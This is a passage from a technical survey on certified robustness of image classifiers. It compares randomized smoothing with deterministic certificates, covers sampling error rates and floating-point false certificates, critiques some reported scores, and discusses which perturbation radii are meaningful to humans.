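| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
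| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual Randomized Smoothing has almost the same clean accuracy as the σ = 0.5 classifier and still certifies some images at radius 2. At every radius, however, one of the fixed-noise classifiers does better, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their own classifier and used the fixed-noise ones off the shelf. Their reported improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are relative gains over Multiscale. The absolute gains are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A leaderboard that ranks each radius separately doesn't measure the method's main advantage, which is that a single classifier works across a range of radii.

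The fixed-noise rows also give a third set of ImageNet scores for Carlini's method. At radius 1, the method certified 54.3% in the original paper, 59.8% in the re-run by Xiao and colleagues and 52.4% in the fixed-noise rows. At radius 2, it certified 29.5%, 31.0% and 24.0%. The scores vary by about seven points at each radius, which is as much as DensePure's like-for-like gain at radius 1, so differences of this size are reliable only when both scores come from the same paper.

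### What limits the scores

Sampling causes every curve to end abruptly, but it has little effect on the scores at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, a certificate at that radius requires p_A to be at least 97.7%. To establish that bound, the classifier must choose the correct class on about 98.2% of 10,000 samples or 97.9% of 100,000. Taking ten times as many samples therefore helps only the few images whose vote share falls between those two values. DensePure set its ImageNet record with a tenth of the samples that Cohen and colleagues used.

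For the l-infinity norm, the number of pixels sets a more basic limit, because converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius divides it by √d for an image of d values. In 2020, Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues showed that other kinds of noise do not avoid this problem. If a proof uses only the vote shares, the l-infinity radius it can certify shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d. To certify a radius of ε, the noise on a typical pixel therefore has to grow in proportion to ε√d.

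Certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet requires an l2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, where 8/255 corresponds to an l2 radius of about 1.74, Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies 8.83% of the images at 1.75, far below the distance networks' scores. At 2/255, where an l2 radius of 0.43 is enough, smoothing still ranks first in the public table. The barrier explains smoothing's weakness at large l-infinity radii, but not any stall in the l2 rankings.

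The shape of the region that f assigns to a class also limits the certified radius. Suppose an input is a single number and f outputs "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" elsewhere. At the midpoint, the true distance to the boundary is 1. With σ = 0.5, 95.4% of noisy copies stay inside the region and the certified radius is about 0.85. With σ = 1, the radius falls to 0.48. With σ = 1.5, fewer than half of the copies stay inside, so the smoothed classifier never outputs "cat". *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that for bounded regions, the largest certifiable radius falls as the number of dimensions grows, and that narrow regions vanish at lower noise levels than wide ones. In its experiments, the average certified radius rose until σ reached a value between 0.5 and 1, then declined.

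This shrinkage helps to explain why adding noise stops helping, but it does not make high-resolution images harder to certify in the l2 norm. The theoretical result keeps the size of the region fixed as dimensions are added, but enlarging a picture moves the classes further apart. If each pixel becomes a block of 7 by 7 identical pixels, every l2 distance grows sevenfold. Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that larger images remain recognizable under more noise. An ImageNet picture is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 picture, and averaging its pixels in blocks of 7 by 7 reduces noise of σ = 0.5 to about 0.07. A CIFAR-10 picture has no spare pixels to average. This is probably why smoothing certifies more of ImageNet than of CIFAR-10 at radius 1, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

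None of these limits fully explains why CIFAR-10 scores at radius 1 stayed between 35% and 40% for several years after 2019. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6%, about three standard errors above the earlier best of 39.8%, with the same theorem, the same noise levels and fewer samples. At least part of the stall must therefore have come from base classifiers that performed poorly on noisy images. Nobody has measured what share of CIFAR-10 images remains recognizable in 97.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, so we don't know how much further these classifiers can improve.

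## What deterministic and probabilistic certificates promise

The main public table ranks deterministic and probabilistic scores in the same lists, although the two kinds of certificate apply to different classifiers and can fail for different reasons.

### The network and its smoothed version

A deterministic certificate applies to the network that the user runs. If the software is correct and the computer's arithmetic is exact, the certificate has no chance of being wrong, so ten thousand certificates are as reliable as one.

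A certificate from randomized smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base network, which may still mislabel an attacked image without added noise. The system can only estimate the smoothed classifier's votes from samples, so both certification and prediction can err by chance. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues outputs too large a radius with a probability of at most 0.1%. To label a new image, the system draws a fresh and usually smaller sample. It returns the leading class only if a statistical test shows that the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. The user chooses the error rate of this test.

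An attacker can use a perturbation just inside the certified radius to bring the vote among noisy copies close to a tie, so that the system often abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong label from the smoothed classifier, but the prediction procedure that estimates the classifier's output can still abstain. On unperturbed ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

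The 0.1% is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the vote share look higher than it is, not an attacker's chance of success. If the sample was not misleading, no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's label.

### How error rates add up

With an error rate of 0.1% per image, a test set of 10,000 images should produce at most ten false certificates on average. That is at most 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy, far less than the uncertainty of about two points from testing on only 500 images. The actual number is probably lower, because an overestimated vote share makes a certificate false only if the network is also nearly as fragile as the worst-case classifier in the smoothing theorem.

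For a system in use, the total number of false certificates matters more than the error rate. If every certificate had the full 0.1% chance of error, at least one of 10,000 would almost certainly be false, and a system that certified a million images a day would issue about 1,000 false certificates daily. Lowering the error rate to one in ten million per image keeps the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 below 0.1%.

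Such a strict rate costs surprisingly little. With n unanimous votes and an error rate of α, the largest possible radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The next table applies this formula to 100,000 samples. The last column gives the share of votes that an image needs for a radius of 2σ, which is 1 when σ = 0.5.

| Error rate per certificate | Expected false certificates in 10,000, at most | Largest radius | Votes needed for a radius of 2σ |
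|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3.81σ | 97.87% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 3.68σ | 97.92% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 3.60σ | 97.97% |

Reducing the allowed error rate α by a factor of 10,000 shortens the largest radius by less than 6%. At a radius of 2σ, images lose their certificate only if their vote share falls within a band 0.1 percentage points wide. With 10,000 samples, the largest radius falls somewhat more, from 3.20σ to 2.95σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

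### The objections to sampling

Hu and colleagues argue in the LipNeXt paper that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical applications, where guarantees must be absolute. They add that a lower rate would require many more noisy copies. But by the formula above, lowering the error rate to one in ten million while keeping the largest radius at 3.81σ takes only about 233,000 samples instead of 100,000. A user who insists on an error rate of exactly zero still can't use smoothing, but at one in ten million, a software bug is probably the greater danger. Deterministic methods can have such bugs too, as the faulty public implementation of SLL showed.

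Hu and colleagues' other objection, that certification takes a lot of computation, is harder to answer. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, as Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026). According to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations have therefore been limited to 1,000 images or fewer. Certification can take even longer on small devices: *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, even with a small network. A Lipschitz network, by contrast, needs only one forward pass to certify an image.

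Two things weaken the objection. Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples, and Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 noisy copies. Sampling can also stop early on easy images. In a comparison in the Laplace-Bridged paper, a method by Václav Voráček, whose confidence intervals allow early stopping, cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, while certified accuracy at radius 1 changed by less than half a point.

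Deterministic certificates can also be slow to compute. De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes 30 hours, which works out to about 11 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for their probabilistic certificates, though on different hardware.

### Scores on the same task

The main argument for smoothing is that it works with any base classifier. Whether this leads to higher scores depends on the norm, the radius and the size of the images.

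| Task | Deterministic | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 64.4% | 52.0% (adaptive smoothing), 68.2% (SmoothAdv with extra data) |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 35.4% | 14.6% (adaptive smoothing) |
| ImageNet, l2 radius 1 | 22.4% | 37% (2019), 67.0% (DensePure) |

The deterministic l-infinity and adaptive smoothing scores come from a comparison by Mao and colleagues, who describe it as preliminary. Adaptive smoothing, a 2024 method by Saiyue Lyu and colleagues, certifies classifiers that process the noisy input in several steps. Mao and colleagues took its results at six noise levels, and the table shows the best result for each radius. Adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy was also lower than MTL-IBP's, by 13 points at 2/255 and 14 points at 8/255.

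At 2/255, the 68.2% that Salman and colleagues reported for smoothing in 2019 is higher than every deterministic score, but their network had extra training data and the deterministic networks did not. The two smoothing results also differ by 16 points, more than the gap between either one and MTL-IBP. The comparison at 2/255 therefore doesn't show which family is better. At 8/255, deterministic methods lead by 21 points, and SortNet widens the lead. The lead is caused by the √d penalty for converting an l2 radius into an l-infinity one.

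On ImageNet the order is reversed. DensePure scores three times as high as LipNeXt, but relies on a separate diffusion model. The fairest comparison is probably between Cohen and colleagues' 37% and LipNeXt's 22.4%, since neither result used generated images or a pretrained model. The ResNet-50 behind the 37% is also many times smaller than LipNeXt.

False certificates can account for only about 0.1 points of these gaps. A valid smoothing score at 99.9% confidence can therefore be listed in the same column as a deterministic one, as long as readers know that the smoothed classifier needs many forward passes for each prediction.

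### When "deterministic" assumes exact arithmetic

The usual proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, about seven decimal digits in the common float32 format, and round after almost every operation, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

The difference can become large when big numbers cancel. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.30 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125, and doing the same to 0.03 gives zero.

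Complete verifiers are vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify images right up to the decision boundary, which leaves no slack. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard were among the first to demonstrate false certificates caused by rounding. Lipschitz certificates seem safer, since they usually underestimate a network's robustness, which leaves some slack. Murray tested whether this slack is enough in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). The tests used a certifier that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes without rounding, so any false certificate had to come from rounding inside the network.

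Murray first searched for any counterexample along the decision boundaries of three small networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. Some certified images had a differently labelled neighbour within the certified radius, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A second search, which started from ordinary test images and used the networks' usual evaluation radii (0.141 to 0.3 in the l2 norm), found no false certificates.

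The result changed when Murray acted as an attacker who controls the weights. The attack adds a huge constant, a million in the MNIST network, to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancels it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, so the certifier's results stay practically the same. But in float32, the rounding errors in the small, meaningful part of each value become about a million times larger.

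| Altered network | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower limits, because the search can miss counterexamples. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40% before the alteration, so a buyer would see no sign of a problem in either its accuracy or its certified accuracy.

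A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's repair keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding. An image earns a certificate only if

margin > Lε + D,

where L limits how fast the margin can change and D is a proven limit on the effect of rounding anywhere in the perturbation ball. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes only milliseconds per image. It cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in higher precision recovered most of the loss. It works only for fully connected ReLU networks so far. Murray also had a computer check the theory but not the certifier program itself.

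Lower precision makes the problem worse. With the 16-bit format float16, Murray found counterexamples at radii up to 0.009, and across formats the radii grew roughly in proportion to the rounding error. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, whose rounding steps are eight times as large as float16's. If the same proportion held, false certificates could occur at radii up to about 0.07, half the customary 36/255. This extrapolates from small networks to a very different one, and certification may use higher precision than training, but it is a good reason to check for false certificates.

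Smoothing has a similar problem, which Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein examined in *Sound randomized smoothing in floating-point arithmetic* (2023). The theorem assumes continuous Gaussian noise, but a computer adds rounded numbers from a finite list, so a base classifier could in principle detect traces of the original image in the rounding. Their remedy, for images with whole-number pixel values, is to sample the noise differently.

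Probably none of this changed the order of the float32 scores in the tables, since Murray found no false certificates at the usual radii for normally trained networks. It matters most when the weights come from someone the user has no reason to trust.

### Certificates from a fitted model

Because sampling takes a lot of computation, researchers have replaced the noisy forward passes with a model of their outcome that requires less. They calculate the radius with the same formula as in ordinary smoothing, but the guarantee may no longer hold.

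Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method with the very high l1 scores on CIFAR-10, works as follows:

1. It runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the activations before the last layer respond to small changes in the input.
2. It assumes that this linear response holds for all the noise, so that the class scores follow a normal distribution.
3. It replaces the resulting spread of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
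4. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the leading class comes first, and turns the count into a lower bound and a radius.

The confidence bound in step 4 covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The paper proves that step 3 becomes accurate as the spread of the class scores shrinks, but the proof contains an unspecified constant and doesn't address the linear approximation in step 1. The certified radius includes no allowance for the error from either step.

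The paper's results show how large the error can be. At σ = 0.5, it tested networks trained without noise, both with real votes and with its own method.

| Network | Radius | Real votes | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 81.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0 | 0.4% | 67.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.2% | 58.2% |

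Certifying a radius of 0.5 at this noise level requires at least 84.1% of the votes. With 100,000 real votes, the sampling error near that threshold is about 0.1 percentage points, so real sampling should certify almost every image whose true vote share meets it. However, it certified only 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. If both columns use the same network, as the description of the experiments suggests, the fitted model overestimates the vote share for about 80% of the test set.

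The paper presents the high scores as evidence that its method no longer needs training on noise. A simpler explanation is that the linear approximation does not account for how badly these networks perform on noisy images. The 81.1% is not a certified accuracy for the smoothed classifier or for the original network, since the smoothing theorem gives the original network no guarantee. The l1 scores come from the same procedure, and none of these scores belongs in the same column as sampled certificates.

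RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, has a better foundation. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from a single clean image. Since the surrogate can be overconfident, Park and colleagues compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of calibration images. They choose a correction δ large enough to cover the overestimate on most of these images, then compute the radius as

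R = σ Φ⁻¹(q − δ),

where q is the predicted vote share of the leading class. On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.26% of images with a positive radius, compared with 70.88% for 10,000 real votes. The savings outweigh the cost of preparing the surrogate after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

However, both figures allow a failure rate of 25%, or up to 2,500 expected failures in 10,000 images. Entries in the main public table must have at least 99.9% confidence, which allows up to ten. Park and colleagues test failure rates down to 1%, but with 1,000 calibration images the method can barely approach 0.1%. At that rate, δ has to cover the worst overestimate in the calibration set, which could make most of the radii very small.

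The failure rate also has a different meaning in RRISE. In ordinary smoothing, the 0.1% limit holds for every image separately, whatever its origin. In RRISE, the limit applies to the average failure rate over images drawn from the same source as the calibration images, so failures may be concentrated on one kind of image. The limit does not cover an image that an attacker has already altered, because that image does not come from the same source.

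The certificate also applies to a different classifier from the one in use. If the bound holds and the radius is positive, the smoothed classifier gives every image in the ball the label that the surrogate gave the original image. But the deployed system returns the surrogate's own label, and the surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once on each image, without noise, so it may label a perturbed image differently. To get the certificate's protection, a user would have to go back to sampling to label the perturbed image.

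### An error in a released certificate

Even a method that samples real votes can calculate its radius from the wrong vote share. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (September 2026), Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar audited the image version of AuditVotes, a smoothing method with publicly released code. AuditVotes discards every noisy copy on which the network's confidence is 90% or less and computes the vote share from the remaining copies. They found that this share does not support the radius AuditVotes reports.

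In one of the paper's examples, the input is a single number and the noise has σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which count as class 0, and those above 1, which count as class 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all noisy values fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so class 0 receives 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting 57.6% into the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the two classes tie at zero, only 0.1 from the input.

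The formula fails because a perturbation changes how many copies survive the filter as well as how they vote. The theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed outcome can change, and "kept and labelled class 0" is such an outcome, while a share of the survivors is not. Khilji and colleagues therefore count the discarded copies in the total and compute

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the shares of all copies that the filter keeps and the network assigns to the leading class and the runner-up. In the example this gives exactly 0.1. The correction changes neither the classifier nor the number of forward passes.

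To test the released classifier itself, they chose 128 images without looking at its output and searched for label changes inside the reported radii. They found 12 and confirmed each with fresh samples. The perturbations were 86% to 99% as long as the reported radius. Because the search could miss cases and covered only 128 images, it doesn't show how common false certificates are in the whole test set.

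The effect on certified accuracy is much clearer. Khilji and colleagues ran three calculations at radius 0.5 on the full CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 similar images.

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, with the released formula | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Filter, with a valid certificate | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| Ordinary smoothing without the filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

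In a test of nine filter settings on separate development images, the best choice was not to filter at all. A leaderboard that copied the reported CIFAR-10 score would place the filter 21 points above ordinary smoothing, although a valid certificate puts it seven points below.

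## How small the certified perturbations are

A valid certificate of either kind covers only changes within the stated radius. Most of the radii commonly used for photographs allow only changes that nobody would notice, so a classifier as reliable as a person would lose almost no accuracy to them.

### What the radii look like

An l-infinity radius is the easiest to picture. At 2/255, a pixel value of 100 in an image file can range from 98 to 102, a shift of 0.8% of the full scale that is invisible on an ordinary screen. At 8/255, it can range from 92 to 108, a shift of 3.1%. Neighbouring pixels can shift in opposite directions, so a smooth area such as a clear sky may show a faint grain up close. The larger customary radius on MNIST, 0.3, is about 77 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, enough to turn a black background visibly grey.

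An l2 radius works like a budget. The attacker can spread it over the whole image or spend it in one place.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Spread evenly, change per value | Spent on a single value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 4.6/255 | full range |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0.66/255 | full range |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 1.3/255 | full range |

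The two most common l2 settings are 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over all the colour values in an image, both allow a change of roughly two thirds of a brightness step per value. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it cannot record a change that small. The l2 certificate also covers images in which some values move by a whole step, up to 1,296 of the 3,072 values on CIFAR-10 (36²) and 65,025 of the 150,528 on ImageNet (255²). Turning a single ImageNet pixel from black to white falls outside the certificate, because it changes three colour values by 1 each and so has an l2 length of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the limit of 1.0.

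### Converting between norms

An l2 certificate needs a radius of at least ε√d to cover an l-infinity radius of ε, where d is the number of input values. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so √d is 388, seven times as large as for CIFAR-10.

| l-infinity radius to cover | l2 radius needed |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 6.09 |

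Converting an l-infinity certificate to the l2 norm loses as much as the reverse conversion. A change with an l2 length of at most 8/255 moves no single value by more than 8/255, so an l-infinity certificate at 8/255 covers it. The certificate guarantees no l2 radius larger than 8/255, or about 0.03.

Smoothing papers got their l-infinity results by converting from l2, counting the images whose l2 radius was at least ε√d. The main public table, SoK Certified Robustness, lists two such results for full-size ImageNet at 1/255, 38.2% for SmoothAdv and 28.6% for the original smoothing paper, both marked as translated from l2. The list is out of date, because DensePure would rank first under the same conversion. It certifies 42.2% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 2.0, more than the 1.52 needed. The table has no smoothing results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

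The conversion also allows a rough comparison between Lipschitz networks and networks trained with bound propagation. An l2 radius of 108/255 covers an l-infinity radius of 1.95/255, just short of 2/255. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at that l2 radius, and the best network trained with bound propagation has 65.08% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. The nine-point difference does not show that LipNeXt is weaker, because its certificate also covers many other changes, such as a large change to a few pixels.

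### Where the standard radii came from

The larger l-infinity radii come from adversarial training research. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained its MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 and its CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. Later work on attacks and defences kept both values.

MNIST leaves little room for radii above 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) repeated the training at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, and it failed above 0.3, where the distortion is plain to see. The task is impossible from 0.5 upwards, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so only images of that class could be classified both correctly and robustly. The failure at 0.4, however, came from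 the training method, since a certified network later reached 87% at that radius.

The smaller radii came from what researchers could prove. In 2018, when Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, extended certified training to larger networks, the best earlier result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 left 80% of test images without a valid certificate. Their headline results were for 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. At the larger radii, their method did much worse, not only on CIFAR-10 but also on MNIST, where the public table credits it with 96.33% at 0.1 but 56.90% at 0.3. (The paper's abstract gives an error of 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which would mean a certified accuracy of 63.6%. The table's figure, 53.89%, is ten points lower.)

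Researchers then chose smaller radii for harder datasets. They use 1/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, although a change of 2/255 is no easier to see there than on CIFAR-10. Research on empirical robustness uses 4/255 on ImageNet. The l2 radii also differ by method. Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt on ImageNet at 36/255 to match Lipschitz papers and at 1.0, about seven times as large, to match smoothing papers.

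Habit probably explains why these values have lasted. Researchers who chose a new radius would have no earlier scores for comparison and would have to re-run competing methods. The values were never based on measurements of what people can see or what attackers do.

### How scores fall as the radius grows

The next table shows how quickly certified accuracy falls for three Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, with figures from Hu and colleagues.

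| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, real images only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

The first LipNeXt network loses 11 to 13 points of certified accuracy each time the radius grows by 36/255, while AOL loses about 7.5, so a ranking at one radius is a poor predictor of the ranking at another.

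In the l-infinity norm, researchers usually train a separate network for each radius, but the scores still drop steeply as the radius grows. The best networks trained with bound propagation certify 65.08% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. The drop is much smaller on MNIST, where the highest scores Mao and colleagues obtained were 98.52% at 0.1 and 93.95% at 0.3. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can undo much of a change by rounding each value to the nearer extreme, whereas pixels in photographs take values across the whole range.

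On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack falls just as fast as certified accuracy when the radius grows, so weak proofs do not explain the steep fall. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used a fast form of adversarial training on one 28-layer architecture and tested it with AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was 76% at 2/255, 42% at 8/255 and 32% at 12/255. Between 2/255 and 8/255 it fell 34 points, compared with 29 for certified accuracy.

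### What a good score would be

An invisible change to an image should not lower a good classifier's accuracy. The natural target for certified accuracy at the small radii is therefore the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts this at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's 65.08% is about 34 points short of that target. Its clean accuracy is 79.21%, so 20 of those points come from images it misclassifies even without an attack, and 14 come from images it classifies correctly but without a certificate. At 8/255, the split is 46 and 18 points. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the clean accuracy lost to certified training, which a comparison of certified scores does not show.

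The best empirical defences provide a second comparison at 8/255. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench was from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. A modified version scored 75.28% under the standard attack, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification.

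The best certified accuracy at this radius, 41.78%, is 32 points lower and is also below the 2017 adversarially trained network's 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists one network with certificates, trained with CROWN-IBP. Its provable accuracy is 32.24%, and it ranks 92nd of 99, just above several defences that later attacks defeated almost completely.

Network size and training data account for much of the 32 points. The leading model has 94 layers and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. EDAC, a strong adversarial training method, reaches only 42.48% accuracy under attack on the seven-layer network normally used for certified training. The rest of the comparison is uncertain because the leading model's true robust accuracy may be lower than 73.71%, and no verifier can determine how much lower.

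Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how high the score at 8/255 could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with a formula of the type

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Even with images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. By their estimate, getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors.

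Such a long extrapolation is not very reliable on its own, but a test with human raters gave a similar figure. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered versions. Based on a rule that combined their answers and confidence, 727 no longer showed a recognizable example of the original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. Assuming people would recognize every image that did not fool the network, their average accuracy would be 90.46%.

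The raters were few and not independent, and the attack targeted the network, not them. An attack designed to confuse people might push their accuracy lower. Still, about 90% is a more sensible target than 100% at 8/255.

| Setting | Highest certified accuracy | Reasonable target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 68.2% | about 99% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 41.78% | about 90% |
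| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 81.7% | about 99% |
| ImageNet, l2 1.0 | 67.0% | about 91% |

### Digits that change inside a certified radius

A guarantee that the network's label stays the same is desirable only if the right answer also stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that on MNIST the right answer often changes. They looked for changes within the radius that alter what a person reads, rather than small changes that alter the network's label.

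They made these images in two ways. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, to find a change that would turn one into the other. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new digit.

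| l-infinity radius | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a CROWN-IBP network with 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4 on images altered within that radius, some by a program and some by hand. On the program's images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with human raters 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but the network often keeps the original label after an alteration that makes people see a different digit, such as a 5 instead of a 3.

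If human judgement is the standard, a perfect classifier must change its label whenever an alteration changes the label people give, so the original image cannot be certified at that radius. Going by the handmade images, a perfect classifier would have a certified accuracy of at most about 12% at 0.4 and 74% at 0.3. The highest score in the public table at 0.3 is 94.02%. The samples are small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that networks have recently gained certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 by ignoring changes that alter the correct label.

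Robust training made this fault worse. On the program's successful images at radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the raters 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Vulnerability grew with the training radius, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network. The standard test set can't reveal the problem because its digits are all centred, straightened and clean, unlike the altered images.

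### Choosing a radius for photographs

A radius small enough to exclude changes to what an image shows also excludes many harmless changes. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple is a change of l2 length 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, and no l2 radius includes the noise while excluding the pineapple. They prove that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since anyone with such a measure could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

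A fixed radius can at best stay below the size at which perturbations start to change what an image shows. On ImageNet, the largest customary l2 radius, 2.0, is about a tenth of the distance from an image of a goldfinch to one of a pineapple, although covering up a small object would take less than that distance. In the l-infinity norm, Tramèr and colleagues cite examples in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another.

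Researchers can therefore go considerably beyond 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and the usual l2 radii on ImageNet before they meet the problem seen on MNIST. The problem already occurs on a small scale at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where human raters could no longer match 727 images to their labels. A certified accuracy close to 100% at that radius would be a sign that the network was no longer classifying images properly by what they show.

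## How much of a higher score is real progress

A new record in certified accuracy can come from a better training method, but also from more careful tuning, a lucky training run or a longer time limit for the verifier. Most papers copy their competitors' scores instead of re-running the methods, so readers cannot tell these causes apart. Two audits of bound-propagation training have re-run the main methods under the same conditions.

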